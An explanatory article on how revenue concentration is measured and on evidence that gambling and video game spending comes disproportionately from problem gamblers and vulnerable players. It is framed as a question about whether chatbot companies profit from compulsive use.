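# Revenue from heavy users and the incentive to encourage compulsive chatbot use

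## What is revenue concentration, and when is it a problem?

Revenue concentration is the degree to which a small share of customers supplies a large share of a company's revenue. Almost every business has some. It is extreme in gambling, which harms many of the customers who lose the most money. Some video games also depend on a small group of big spenders. Chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that answer a user in ordinary language, have heavy users too, some of whom talk to them for hours a day. If a few people supply most of the money for any of these products, does the company profit from making them use it more?

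Revenue concentration can give a company an incentive to encourage compulsive use, but concentration alone does not show that the incentive exists. The company may depend on a few customers who are rich, who need the product for work, or whom it cannot push to spend more.

### Measuring concentration

Suppose a company has 100 customers. Five of them spend $100 a month each, fifteen spend $20 and the other eighty spend $2.50. The company takes in $1,000 a month: $500 from the five, $300 from the fifteen and $200 from the eighty. So the top 5 percent of customers supply half the revenue, and the top 20 percent supply 80 percent. Economists call such figures top shares. They are easy to read, but each one depends on what percentage of customers the analyst chooses to count as the top.

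The Lorenz curve shows how revenue divides at every possible cutoff. It ranks customers from the smallest spender to the biggest and plots the share of revenue supplied by each fraction of them, starting from the bottom. If everyone spent the same, the curve would be a straight diagonal. In the example, it falls far below that diagonal. The lowest 80 percent of customers supply 20 percent of revenue, the lowest 95 percent supply half, and the top five people supply the rest.

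The Gini coefficient measures that sag. It is the area between the diagonal and the curve divided by the area under the diagonal, and it runs from 0 (all customers spend the same) to 1 (one customer does all the spending). In the example, the area under the curve is 0.17 and the area under the diagonal is 0.5, so the coefficient is (0.5 − 0.17) / 0.5, or 0.66. Our World in Data's *Measuring inequality* (2023) gives a second method, which divides the average gap between two people picked at random by twice the mean. The average gap in the example is $13.20 and the mean is $10, which also gives 0.66.

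The Gini coefficient responds weakly to changes among the biggest spenders, as Our World in Data points out for incomes. Suppose one of the five $100 customers starts to spend $420 and the other four drop to $20. Total revenue stays at $1,000. The top 1 percent's share of it rises from 10 percent to 42 percent, but the Gini coefficient rises only from 0.66 to 0.68. Top shares are therefore a better measure for a company that depends on a few customers.

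The Gini coefficient also depends on who counts as a customer. If the company gives a free version to 900 more people and the analyst includes them, the coefficient rises to 0.97, although the amount each existing customer pays hasn't changed. *Gambling Spending and Its Concentration on Problem Gamblers* (Fiedler, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) applies the measure to gambling and likewise warns that a high value can come from a few very heavy consumers, many very light ones, or both.

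Revenue also tends to look more concentrated when it is measured over a longer period, because longer periods include more people who buy once and don't return. *Marketing's 60/20 Pareto Law* (Sharp, Romaniuk and Graham, 2019) includes a study of 22 grocery categories in Europe, in which the top 20 percent of a brand's buyers typically supplied 40 percent of its sales over a quarter, 50 percent over a year and 60 percent over five years. *Pareto Distributions in Online Casino Gambling* (Deng, Lesch and Clark, 2021) found the same pattern among about 30,900 people who played at an online casino in British Columbia. The top 20 percent accounted for 81 percent of losses in one month and 90 percent over a year. When the analysis followed only people who had played in the first month, the share stayed near 81 percent, so newcomers who played only briefly explain at least part of the rise. A monthly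 figure from one company and a yearly figure from another are therefore not comparable.

The company in the example is somewhat unusual, but less than one might think. In *The Pareto rule in marketing revisited*, McCarthy and Winer (2019) found that the top 20 percent of customers supplied an average of 67 percent of sales at 339 listed companies outside packaged consumer goods. The figure was 59 percent for subscription businesses and 68 percent for the others. Among consumer brands, Sharp and colleagues had earlier found an average of 59 percent over a year, ranging from 44 percent for hair conditioner to 68 percent for dog food. A high figure need not indicate compulsion, since some people buy more dog food because they have several dogs.

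A top share measures where revenue comes from now and does not predict where additional revenue will come from. Sharp and colleagues report that even for a stable brand, half of last year's heaviest buyers fall out of the top 20 percent this year, and they advise brands to look for growth among light buyers. A company with very concentrated revenue may still prefer to focus on its heaviest buyers. To earn another $50 a month, the company in the example needs its five biggest customers to spend 10 percent more. To get the same $50 from the bottom eighty, it would need each of them to spend 25 percent more, or it would need twenty new customers like them. But the five biggest customers already spend $100 each, and may have no more money to give or no use for more of the product.

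### Heavy, compulsive and vulnerable

A heavy user is a person near the top of the distribution of time, messages or money spent on a product, whatever the reason. Use is compulsive when a person has trouble controlling it and continues despite harm to themselves. A vulnerable user is someone more likely than most people to be harmed by heavy use, for example because of age, isolation, illness or a gambling problem. A person can fit one of these descriptions without the others. A lonely fifteen-year-old who opens a chatbot twice a week is vulnerable, but the use is neither heavy nor compulsive.

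A programmer who works with a chatbot from nine to six is a heavy user, perhaps one of the heaviest on the service, but this use isn't compulsive if the programmer closes the chatbot at six and gives it no further thought. *Socio-occupational factors and problematic internet use*, a study of Romanian adults, defines problematic internet use by poor control and damage to daily life, and notes that long hours online may reflect the demands of a job. Psychologists who study video games also separate high engagement from addiction. According to *Contextualising video game engagement and addiction in mental health*, health complaints and psychiatric symptoms distinguish the two, but hours of play may not.

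Researchers have only recently begun to measure problematic chatbot use. The scoping review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* notes that addiction to social chatbots has no official diagnosis, and researchers mostly adapt criteria from gambling-like disorders, gaming and internet use. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) call AI use problematic when people struggle to control it and it interferes with the rest of their lives. They measured this in 114 American adults with a ten-item scale. People who used chatbots more often tended to score higher, but the correlation was 0.44, so frequency accounts for about a fifth of the variation in scores. Using chatbots for emotional purposes, such as managing one's feelings, correlated more strongly with the scores, at 0.69.

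Only seven of the 114 respondents scored above the midpoint of the scale. The emotional link is probably partly built in, since the scale was designed to identify people who turn to a chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety. The top answer to the frequency question was "multiple times per day", which groups someone who programs with a chatbot all day with someone who asks it for two recipes. A finer measure of time might correlate with problematic use more strongly or more weakly. The study does support the conclusion that a usage log is a poor substitute for asking people whether they can stop.

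Gambling researchers have an older and better tested instrument, and much of the evidence on gambling revenue rests on it. The Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI) consists of nine questions. It asks whether a person has:

- bet more than they could really afford to lose
- needed larger amounts to get the same excitement
- gone back another day to win back losses
- borrowed money or sold something in order to gamble
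- felt that they might have a problem
- had health problems from gambling, including stress or anxiety
- heard criticism of their betting from other people
- caused financial problems for themselves or their household
- felt guilty about their gambling

Each answer scores from 0 for "never" to 3 for "almost always", so the total runs from 0 to 27. The *Gambling Survey for Great Britain*, published yearly by the regulator, the Gambling Commission, classes a total of 1 or 2 as low risk, 3 to 7 as moderate risk, and 8 or more as problem gambling, which means the person will have suffered some harm and may have lost control.

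The index is useful here because none of its nine questions is about how many hours a person gambles or how many dollars they lose, so a researcher can compare scores with spending without circular reasoning. In the Gambling Commission's *Exploring the relationship between gambling activities and Problem Gambling Severity Index scores*, a score of 0 covers people who gamble, "including heavily", and report none of the nine problems, which would include the gambling counterpart of the programmer.

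The bands are only approximate. People within the same band do not all face the same risk of harm, according to an independent review published by the British charity GambleAware. Definitions also vary. The Gambling Commission uses "problem gambling" only for scores of 8 and above, while Fiedler and colleagues count everyone who scores 3 or more as a problem gambler. Answers also depend on how people are surveyed. The Commission's survey typically finds higher scores than face-to-face surveys do, and research attributed a good part of the gap to interviewers, whose involvement biases answers downward.

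### The share of revenue from people at risk

With a screen such as the PGSI, one can ask what part of a company's revenue comes from an at-risk group. Fiedler and colleagues point out that two things decide it: how common such people are among the customers, and how much they spend compared with others. Write π for the group's share of customers, and k for the number of times more its average member spends than the average other customer. Then the group's share of revenue, S, is

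S = πk / (πk + 1 − π)

The derivation is short. Let the average other customer spend one unit. For each customer of the company, the at-risk group brings in πk units and everyone else brings in 1 − π. S is the first amount divided by the sum of both. When k is 1, the at-risk group spends like everyone else and S equals π. As k grows, even a small group comes to supply a large part of the revenue:

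| At-risk share of customers (π) | S when k = 5 | S when k = 20 | S when k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 34% |
| 5% | 21% | 51% | 72% |
| 10% | 36% | 69% | 85% |

In one French survey that Fiedler and colleagues analyzed, about 5 percent of gamblers scored 3 or more on the PGSI and supplied 40 percent of spending, which implies a k of about 13. Those who scored 8 or more supplied 17 percent. Any claim about revenue from problem gamblers should therefore state the cutoff it uses.

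The formula also shows why a Gini coefficient cannot replace S. If five of the 100 customers in the earlier example are at risk, S depends on which five. If they are the five who spend $100, k is 19 and S is 50 percent. If they are five of the people who spend $2.50, S is 1.25 percent. The Gini coefficient is 0.66 in both cases. Fiedler and colleagues nevertheless propose the coefficient as a warning sign for regulators, because spending records are easier to get than PGSI scores. Across 12 combinations of game type and place, the coefficient rose with the revenue share of problem gamblers (a correlation of 0.73), but it showed no significant link with how common problem gamblers were. Twelve data points from France and Québec are weak evidence for a rule about gambling, and even weaker evidence for a rule about chatbots, where the heaviest spenders may be software firms.

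The same researchers define "excess spending" as S minus π, the gap between a group's share of revenue and its share of customers. If the five $100 customers are at risk, that is 50 minus 5, or 45 percentage points. They interpret it as the share of revenue that would disappear if these people spent like their peers. The subtraction slightly understates that loss. If the five cut back to the average of the other 95 customers, about $5.26 each, the company would lose 47 percent of its revenue. Either figure roughly estimates how much revenue the company would give up by fixing the problem.

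### When concentration creates a harmful incentive

A company has an incentive to encourage harmful use when three conditions hold together:

1. Its revenue or profit rises with heavy use.
2. Its heavy users are disproportionately vulnerable.
3. It can increase their use through the design of the product.

Each can fail while the other two hold, so the sections that follow test each in turn.

With a flat fee, a company can earn the same amount from heavy and light users. University of the People's *Did Netflix Break the 80/20 Rule?* (2019) gives the example of a film buff who used to buy several DVDs a month and a casual viewer who bought one every few months. Netflix turned both into subscribers paying $10.99. An extra hour of viewing brings in no direct revenue, and an extra hour with a chatbot uses computing power that the company pays for. However, heavy use may also keep a subscriber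 from canceling.

Dog food meets the condition on revenue, since people who buy more pay more, but its heavy buyers are not especially vulnerable. A pharmacy earns more from the patients who take the most sleeping pills, and some of them are dependent on the pills, but the doctor sets the dose, so the pharmacy can't raise it by redesigning its shop.

Even a company that cannot increase vulnerable people's use, as in the pharmacy case, may lose money by helping them cut down. If its revenue rises with use and its heavy users are vulnerable, it has a reason not to help. Fiedler and colleagues similarly argue that gambling operators' financial interests are unlikely to fit well with programs meant to reduce problem gamblers' spending.

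The incentive can also exist when no one at the company wants to exploit people or knows who is vulnerable. Sales records contain amounts and dates, not PGSI scores. A product team may test several versions of a feature and keep the one that raises use the most without ever thinking about compulsion. But if all three conditions hold, a good part of the increase in use is likely to come from people who were already having trouble stopping.

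## How much gambling revenue comes from people with gambling problems?

Most surveys put the share of gambling revenue that comes from people with gambling problems between 15 and 45 percent, although they define a problem in different ways. Single products vary more widely, from about a tenth for lotteries in Québec to three quarters for slot machines there. Operators, the companies that run the gambling, could probably give better figures. The Gambling Commission has asked British operators to estimate the share, but the answers are confidential, according to Wardle, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Is the economic model of gambling dependent on problem gambling?*

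Researchers therefore survey gamblers about their spending and any gambling problems, or persuade operators to share records of what each account staked, won and lost.

### What gamblers report

Fiedler and colleagues analyzed surveys from Québec and Germany as well as France. They had usable answers on spending from 8,794 gamblers in France, 7,529 in Québec and 2,923 in Germany. The German interviewers used psychiatric criteria for gambling disorder instead of the PGSI. Problem gamblers supplied about 31 percent of spending in Québec and 32 percent in Germany, compared with 40 percent in France. French gamblers who scored 8 or more on the PGSI spent an average of €13,424 a year, against €430 for those who scored below 3. In Québec the averages were $23,928 and $492. However, only 75 people in the French sample and 38 in the Québec sample scored 8 or more, so adding or removing a few big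 losers would have changed the results noticeably.

The type of game matters more than the country. In Québec, 8 percent of sports bettors and 9 percent of slot machine players scored 3 or more, but they accounted for 16 percent of the spending on sports betting and 76 percent of the spending on slot machines. The average problem gambler spent about twice as much as other players on sports betting and about 34 times as much on slot machines. Lotteries had the lowest shares in both places, 10.5 percent in Québec and 24 percent in France. The other games ranked differently in the two places. In France, table games such as roulette had the highest share, 76 percent, while slot machines had 41 percent.

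Problem gambling seems to cause only a small part of the concentration in gambling spending. Fiedler and colleagues interpret the correlation between the Gini coefficient and problem gamblers' share of revenue as evidence that problem gambling concentrates spending, but in their own data the coefficient is already high among gamblers who scored below 3. Including problem gamblers raises it from 0.80 to 0.84 in France, from 0.75 to 0.80 in Québec and from 0.86 to 0.88 in Germany.

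Wardle and colleagues used the same method on British members of an online panel who bet on sports at least once a month. In the autumn of 2020, 14.1 percent of 2,980 bettors had a PGSI score of 3 or more, and they accounted for 43.5 percent of spending on all gambling. The revenue-share formula gives a k of about 4.7, meaning that they spent about 4.7 times as much as the average other bettor. The study's other result was lower. In an earlier wave, which covered the three months before the pandemic, 13.1 percent of 3,865 bettors scored 3 or more, and they accounted for 28.5 percent of spending, a k of 2.6.

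The sample of regular sports bettors left out people who only buy an occasional lottery ticket, who rarely have gambling problems and spend very little. Leaving them out raises the share of problem gamblers in the sample. It also lowers k, because the comparison group gambles often.

A few very large answers also influenced the results. Before the pandemic, bettors who scored 3 or more accounted for 93 percent of the sample's spending at online casinos. They spent an average of £1,573 in three months, but their median was £40. One answer of £100,000 or more made up at least two fifths of the total. Wardle and colleagues kept such answers because operators do have customers who spend this much. When they removed these answers as a check, this group's excess spending at online casinos fell from more than 50 percentage points to 21.5, which is still considerable.

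The most quoted American figure comes from a study for the Connecticut Department of Mental Health and Addiction Services (2024). It estimated that problem gamblers, 1.8 percent of the state's adults, supplied 51 percent of spending on sports betting. The 1.8 percent is a share of all adults, but only about 10 percent of adults in Connecticut bet on sports. If every problem gambler bet on sports, they would make up about 18 percent of sports bettors. The estimate is also based on a small number of problem gamblers. *2023 CT Problem Gambling Prevalence Survey* (Volberg, 2024) reports that 5,239 adults completed the population survey, a response rate of 12 percent. About 94 people would be 1.8 percent of that sample.

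People with gambling problems supplied 21.5 percent of spending on all legal gambling in Connecticut. Their share was 12 percent for lotteries, 21 percent for online casinos and 37 percent for land-based casinos. The department's study converts the overall share into about $400 million a year, but this assumes that visitors resemble residents. People from other states supplied about half of Connecticut casinos' revenue, and the survey didn't cover them. The study also found that at-risk gamblers, another 4.9 percent of adults, supplied 49 percent of spending. Together, the two groups supplied about 71 percent, and a definition as broad as that of Fiedler and colleagues would give a share closer to that than to 21.5 percent.

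The table gives the value of k that each survey implies. The Connecticut value is based on problem gamblers as a share of people who gamble, not of all adults.

| Survey | Group | Share of gamblers (π) | Share of spending (S) | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | PGSI 3 or more | 4.8% | 40% | 13 |
| Québec | PGSI 3 or more | 2.7% | 31% | 16 |
| Germany | 3 or more psychiatric criteria | 4.6% | 32% | 10 |
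| British sports bettors, before the pandemic | PGSI 3 or more | 13.1% | 28.5% | 2.6 |
| British sports bettors, autumn 2020 | PGSI 3 or more | 14.1% | 43.5% | 4.7 |
| Connecticut | Problem gamblers only | 2.6% | 21.5% | 10 |

### What account records show

The best account data come from Britain. For *Patterns of Play Technical Report 2*, Forrest and McHale (2022) obtained records from seven large online operators covering July 2018 to June 2019. They drew a sample of 139,152 accounts themselves, deliberately including many frequent gamblers, and weighted it to represent all 10.2 million accounts that the operators' customers had used. The top 1 percent of accounts by total stakes supplied 37 percent of revenue, the top 10 percent supplied 79 percent, and the top 20 percent supplied 89 percent.

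The average account lost about £275 over the year. Given the shares above, accounts in the top 1 percent brought in about £10,300 each on average, and those in the bottom 80 percent about £37. About 81 percent of accounts either won money or lost less than £200, while 3.1 percent lost more than £2,000 and 1.1 percent lost more than £5,000.

In *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*, Forrest and McHale (2024) ranked accounts by stakes because, when some players win, ranking by losses can attribute more than 100 percent of revenue to the top accounts. Suppose a casino's losing customers lose $120 in total, including $100 lost by the top fifth, and a few lucky players win $30. The casino keeps $90, so the top fifth supply 111 percent of its revenue. Deng and colleagues, who give this example, avoided such results in their study of the British Columbia online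 casino by counting winners' losses as zero. Forrest and McHale object that a big gambler who wins a jackpot this year will probably lose next year and is just as valuable to the casino.

Deng and colleagues found that losses were more concentrated over a year than over a month. The top 1 percent of gamblers accounted for 24 percent of losses in one month and 30 percent over the year. Besides the influx of newcomers, this is probably partly because the heaviest gamblers were more likely to keep playing. About 80 percent of the top fifth in the first month were still playing a year later, compared with about 60 percent of everyone else.

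A newer and much larger study by Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths covers 926,086 online casino players in six countries. In the United States, the top 20 percent of players placed 95 percent of the total bet, according to *New Study*, a summary by the gambling law professor Rose (2026). This is a share of the money bet, not of revenue, so it is not directly comparable with the 89 percent of revenue in Britain.

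Gambling losses are much less concentrated in Norway. *Concentration of gambling spending by product type* (Rossow, Kesaite and colleagues, 2024) analyzed a random sample of 39,995 customers of Norsk Tipping, the state gambling monopoly. The top 10 percent accounted for 52 percent of losses in 2019, and the top 1 percent for 18 percent. Most of these customers play the lottery, and the company stops anyone from gambling further once they have lost 20,000 kroner (about €1,700) in a month, so the lower concentration reflects both the mix of games and the loss limit.

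The Norwegian data also show that a regulator who looked only at Gini coefficients could mistake a game with high losses for one of the safer ones. Belago, a gambling terminal in bingo halls, had the highest average loss of the 14 games in the study, at 8,153 kroner a year, but its Gini coefficient was only 0.64, about the same as for several lotteries. Belago has its own, tighter loss limit, which prevents a few people from losing vastly more than the rest.

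### How far to trust each kind of data

An operator's account records accurately show how much a customer loses with that operator, but not whether the loss causes harm. A surgeon might easily absorb a £5,000 loss that would ruin a cleaner. Forrest and McHale cite Australian research in which only 7 to 12 percent of people who gambled above the recommended limits had experienced harm. Records can also understate a person's total losses, because many gamblers have accounts with several operators and each operator's records cover only its own accounts.

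Surveys can measure harm, but people report their gambling spending very inaccurately. Forrest and McHale describe a study in which researchers asked 514 customers of an Australian betting site how much they had won or lost there in the past thirty days, then checked the answers against the site's records. Only 4.1 percent of the customers came within 10 percent of the true figure. Fiedler and colleagues cite an Australian household survey in which slot machine players reported 2.9 percent of their actual losses.

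Such errors do not necessarily distort an estimate of the revenue share. If everyone reported a tenth of what they lost, k and S would stay the same. The estimate is distorted when problem gamblers misreport by a different factor from everyone else. Rossow and colleagues note that the heaviest spenders typically underestimate their losses, which would make the surveys' shares too low. But Forrest and McHale warn that paid online panels, such as the one Wardle and colleagues used, tend to contain too many problem gamblers, which would make the shares too high. The size of each error is unknown, so it isn't clear whether the shares are too high or too low overall.

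Wardle and colleagues acknowledge that most of their respondents probably reported how much they bet rather than how much they lost. A person who bets £100 on a slot machine that pays back 95 percent can expect to lose £5, while one who spends £100 on a lottery that pays back half can expect to lose £50. If problem gamblers prefer games that pay back more, their share of the money bet will exceed their share of operators' revenue. The 43.5 percent may therefore be too high as an estimate of revenue, even for this sample.

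### Linking spending records to harm

A few studies combine recorded spending with a sign of harm. Deng and colleagues had no survey answers, so they used self-exclusion, in which gamblers ask to be barred for a set period, as the sign of harm. About three quarters of self-excluders have a gambling disorder, according to screening questionnaires. Among the 20 percent of customers who lost the most at the British Columbia casino, 16 percent had excluded themselves at some point since opening their accounts, compared with 6 percent of the rest. That top fifth made up 41 percent of all self-excluders.

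These numbers probably understate the share of revenue that comes from problem gamblers, because many of them never exclude themselves, and those who do can't lose money there while the ban lasts. Still, 84 percent of the people who lost the most had no record of self-exclusion, and the study doesn't show how many of them had a gambling problem.

Deng and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Tom, LaPlante and Shaffer, who matched customers' accounts at the European gambling site bwin with their answers to a short screening questionnaire. Of the small group of customers who supplied 80 percent of spending, 53 percent had signs of disordered gambling, compared with 26 percent of the others. These figures may not hold for all of bwin's customers, because only 2 percent answered the questionnaire, and the high rate among the lighter gamblers suggests that people with problems were especially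 willing to answer.

Forrest and McHale's British project included a similar follow-up survey, which 1,806 account holders from two of the operators answered in September 2021. Those who had spent more in 2018–19 were more likely to have gambling problems, the University of Liverpool reports. Among people who had since cut down, 19 percent of those with the largest losses said cutting down had been difficult, compared with 2 percent of those who had made a profit. The operators had recorded the spending at the time, so people's current troubles are less likely to have distorted the spending figures. However, some people may have developed or overcome a problem in the two-year gap before the survey.

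Unlike betting accounts, bank records let researchers check whether a large gambling loss is also large relative to a person's income. Muggleton and colleagues (2021), in *The association between gambling and financial, social and health outcomes in big financial data*, used a British bank's records on up to 6.5 million people to measure gambling as a proportion of income. People who spent a larger proportion had more financial distress and, later, higher rates of unemployment and disability. These are associations, and some people may gamble more because their lives are already going badly. But the direction of cause matters less for a company's incentives than the fact that its best customers are often in difficulty.

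### VIP schemes

Operators know which customers lose the most, and for years British operators courted them through VIP schemes that offered bonuses, free bets, tickets to sports events and a personal account manager. Forrest and McHale's figures help to explain why this was worth the cost. An operator can afford many phone calls to a customer who brings in £10,300 a year, but none to one who brings in £37. *The Guardian* reported in January 2020, citing a Gambling Commission document, that one operator took 83 percent of its deposits from the 2 percent of customers in its VIP scheme.

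The Commission's enforcement cases show how some operators treated these customers. In March 2020 the Commission announced that Betway would pay £11.6 million for failings in its dealings with seven VIPs. One had deposited more than £8 million and lost more than £4 million over four years, and Betway had not properly checked where the money came from. The next month the Commission announced a £13 million penalty for Caesars Entertainment UK. One of Caesars' VIPs, who had previously self-excluded from gambling and showed signs of a problem, lost £240,000 in 13 months.

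These are the worst cases, because they come from companies that a regulator penalized for breaking its rules. They don't show how a typical VIP fared, or how much less VIPs would have lost without the bonuses. But a VIP scheme is direct evidence of intent, because a company has to decide to hire a manager for its largest losers, whereas its revenue can become concentrated without it trying.

Operators can also raise a customer's spending by selling a second kind of gambling. In Forrest and McHale's data, people who only bet on events such as football matches lost an average of £135 a year, while people who also played casino-type games lost £602. The second group held a quarter of the accounts and supplied 55 percent of revenue. Some of these people would have gambled heavily anyway, so an operator can't expect every customer who only bets to lose £602 a year after taking up casino games.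 Forrest and McHale still see a strong incentive for operators to try to get bettors to play casino games as well.

### The industry's reply

Defenders of the industry argue that its biggest customers are mostly well-off people who enjoy gambling and can afford it, which Deng and colleagues call the "healthy and wealthy" view. That description fits many customers. In most of the surveys above, people without a gambling problem supply more than half of the revenue, and some of them spend a great deal.

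The biggest customers in general do not seem to be mostly rich. If they were, few of them would be likely to live in poor areas. Forrest and McHale found that people in the most deprived fifth of neighborhoods held 24 percent of the accounts that lost more than £2,000, slightly more than their 22.6 percent share of all accounts. This is not conclusive, because a rich person can live in a poor neighborhood, and Forrest and McHale caution against treating a neighborhood's deprivation as a measure of an individual's.

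Income differences also look too small to explain the spending gap. Fiedler and colleagues cite Canadian figures in which the richest fifth of households spent less than twice as much on gambling as the poorest fifth ($536 a year compared with $296). In their surveys, the most severe problem gamblers spent 24 to 49 times as much as people without a problem. The household averages could hide a few very rich gamblers, but such people can't account for the higher rates of gambling disorder and self-exclusion among the biggest losers.

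The VIP cases further weaken the reply. An operator that defends itself by saying its customers are wealthy should know whether they are, but Betway had not properly checked where one VIP's millions came from.

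## Are the biggest spenders in video games rich or vulnerable?

Surveys of players suggest that the biggest spenders in video games are not noticeably richer than other players and are more likely to have a gambling or gaming problem. But most big spenders score below the cutoff for such a problem on screening questionnaires. Many games also don't depend on big spenders.

### How free-to-play games earn money

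A free-to-play game costs nothing to download, and the company earns money by selling things inside it. *Lifting the Lid on Loot-Boxes* (Close and Lloyd, 2021) traces the model to Asian companies that faced heavy counterfeiting, since pirates can't undercut a free game. Many players never pay. In *Heavy spenders in digital games* (Meschik, Hammer and colleagues, 2026), 818 of the 1,952 Austrian pupils who had played games with in-game purchases had bought something in the past year.

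Some players buy loot boxes with random contents, such as packs of footballers in EA's FIFA games. Others buy items they can see in advance, such as a costume or a stronger weapon. A battle pass is a one-time payment that lets a player unlock items by continuing to play, so anyone who stops early gets less for the money. Many games price items in a virtual currency that players buy, which makes it harder to work out what an item costs in dollars. Expiring offers pressure players to decide quickly. *Predatory Monetisation* (Petrovskaya and Zendle, 2021) cataloged 35 sales techniques that players considered unfair, misleading or aggressive.

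A boxed game brings in the same amount from every buyer, whereas in-game purchases often have no upper limit, as Games Globally's *Mobile Game Monetization* points out. A very small group can therefore supply most of the money. In the antitrust case between Epic Games and Apple, the court found that less than 0.5 percent of Apple accounts generated 53.7 percent of App Store billings in the third quarter of 2017, according to Mobile Dev Memo's *The App Store is the games store. Apple should recognize this*. Each of those accounts paid more than $450 that quarter, mostly in games. But more than 80 percent of accounts spent virtually nothing, so 0.5 percent of all accounts is roughly 2.5 percent of paying ones. The top spenders' shares of spending given below count only paying players.

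### What loot box buyers earn and spend

Like gambling operators, game companies have suggested that their biggest customers simply have high incomes. Close and Lloyd's team tested this by combining six survey datasets covering 7,767 loot box buyers. The 5 percent who spent more than $100 a month accounted for about half the spending, and the top 2 percent for about a third.

Spending had a rank correlation of 0.34 with scores on the PGSI, a nine-question gambling screen. A rank correlation compares people's order on each measure, so a few very large answers can't dominate it. Among the 5,933 buyers who reported their earnings, spending had a correlation of 0.02 with earnings, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

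Almost a third of the top 5 percent of loot box buyers were problem gamblers, and the rest scored below the threshold for problem gambling. If the problem gamblers spent as much on average as the others in that group, they supplied about a sixth of all loot box spending. Problem gamblers who spent less than $100 a month would add to that share. The estimate is at the low end of the range for gambling itself.

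The result for earnings weakens the industry's explanation but doesn't rule it out. The correlation mostly reflects the many buyers who spend little, and a student with no salary may have rich parents. But people can get into difficulty without spending thousands. One young man told the researchers that easily half the pay from his first job had gone on FIFA.

*Loot box spending is associated with greater distress* (Drummond, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared loot box spending with disposable income in two existing surveys. In the first, which covered several countries, about 1.4 percent of participants reported spending at least half of their disposable income on loot boxes, and about 0.3 percent reported spending all of it or more. The estimated risk of extreme psychological distress was twice as high for someone who spent all their disposable income on loot boxes as for someone who spent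 none, but the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when the model included gambling problems. The second survey, from China, showed no link between distress and the share of disposable income spent on loot boxes.

### Loot boxes or overspending in general

Problem gambling seems to be more closely linked to spending on loot boxes than to spending on fixed-price items such as costumes. Zendle and Cairns (2018), in *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, asked 7,422 adult gamers about the two kinds of purchase separately. Gambling severity accounted for 5.4 percent of the variation in loot box spending, but only 0.4 percent of the variation in other in-game spending. On average, problem gamblers spent between $20 and $40 a month on loot boxes, while people who scored 0 on the Problem Gambling Severity Index spent between $1 and $10. The two groups did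 not differ significantly in their other purchases.

An effect of 5.4 percent is too small to predict how much any one person will spend, although Zendle and Cairns consider it comparable to the link between problem gambling and alcohol dependence. Their respondents were Reddit volunteers who knew that the survey was about loot boxes and gambling. That knowledge doesn't seem to explain the result, because a second survey by the same researchers, *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling* (2019), found an effect of 5.1 percent among 1,172 gamers who did not know its purpose.

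A more direct test became possible on March 24, 2019, when Blizzard stopped selling loot boxes in Heroes of the Storm, a free team game. Players could still win loot boxes by playing and buy costumes directly. *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* (Zendle, 2019) surveyed 112 players just before the change and again two months later. The table shows their average monthly spending in the game.

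| PGSI score | Players | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | $8.47 | $8.47 |
| 1 to 4 | 29 | $11.37 | $6.58 |
| 5 to 7 | 9 | $21.11 | $38.88 |
| 8 or more | 15 | $83.86 | $48.46 |

The sample's total spending, calculated by multiplying each group's average by its number of players, fell 22 percent after the change, from about $2,277 to $1,767. The 15 problem gamblers spent $531 less, and everyone else together spent $21 more. Problem gamblers' share of the spending fell from 55 percent to 41 percent. These shares don't apply to the whole game, because problem gamblers made up 13 percent of this sample, compared with 1.4 percent of Zendle and Cairns's sample.

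If the result is right, a product's design can raise spending by vulnerable people in particular, and a company that changes the design gives up revenue. But the evidence is fragile. After Zendle corrected for multiple comparisons, the fall in spending among problem gamblers was statistically significant in one type of test but not in another. The study also had no comparison game, and people who happen to report a month of high spending tend to spend less later anyway.

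Zendle also discarded 91 people from the first survey because they said they had spent more in a single session than in the whole month. Of these, 58 were problem gamblers, compared with only 15 in the final sample. When Zendle put such respondents back in, problem gamblers still cut their spending significantly, but so did low-risk gamblers.

A company may also be able to replace the lost revenue. In 2019 Epic Games began showing Fortnite players what was in a loot box before they bought it, and Close and Lloyd report that Fortnite remained the world's most profitable game. So a ban on loot boxes, such as Belgium's, need not make a game unprofitable.

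### Adolescents who spend the most

Meschik and colleagues surveyed 2,308 Austrian pupils aged 10 to 19 about all their in-game purchases, not only loot boxes. The 818 who had bought something in the past year had spent a total of €138,952. The top 10 percent, 85 pupils who had each spent at least €400, accounted for 61.4 percent of that. One pupil reported spending €12,000, almost 9 percent of the total. Excluding that pupil, the other 84 still accounted for about 58 percent of the remaining spending, so the concentration doesn't depend on one person.

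The big spenders did not come from richer families. They averaged 9.58 out of 13 on a scale that asks about things like cars and vacations, compared with 9.71 for the other payers. They spent an average of €1,005 in the year, or about €84 a month. Among pupils who reported how much money they had available each month, the median was €50.

The big spenders were also more likely than the others to have a gaming disorder, in which a person loses control over playing and it disrupts their daily life. The rates were 14.1 percent and 4.2 percent. The association remained after Meschik and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and family affluence.

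Yet pupils with signs of a disorder accounted for only a modest share of spending. Those with a gaming disorder were 5.3 percent of payers and accounted for 10.3 percent of spending, so on average they spent about twice as much as other payers. Those with a probable gambling disorder were 3.9 percent of payers and accounted for 14.7 percent, or about four times as much each. In the national gambling surveys, this ratio was between 10 and 16. The gambling result is uncertain because only 103 pupils had gambled and answered the questions about gambling disorder, and the German translation of those questions had not been validated.

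Meschik accepts that most players seem to use in-game purchases without problems, but argues that this does not excuse the lack of protection for those who do have problems (Dolan, 2026, *Free-to-play video games carry heavy financial costs*).

The pupils had to remember a year of purchases, many of them small and paid for in different ways, so the biggest spenders may have understated their spending, as heavy gamblers tend to. The bwin study matched a company's payment records with a screening questionnaire for online gambling, but none of these studies did the same for video games. Meschik and colleagues call for independent access to such records.

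### Which comes first

The surveys can't show whether loot boxes lead to gambling problems or attract people who already have them. *A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes* (Palmer, Brooks and Clark, 2025) followed young adults in British Columbia for six months. Among those who did not gamble at the start, people who spent more on loot boxes were more likely to have taken up gambling by the end. Spending on items with known contents did not predict who took up gambling.

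The study was small, with only 54 of the non-gamblers answering the second survey, and its result on taking up gambling comes from an analysis that also drew on the team's earlier, larger study. Across the whole sample, people who dropped out had typically spent twice as much on loot boxes as those who stayed, so the study lost many of the heaviest buyers.

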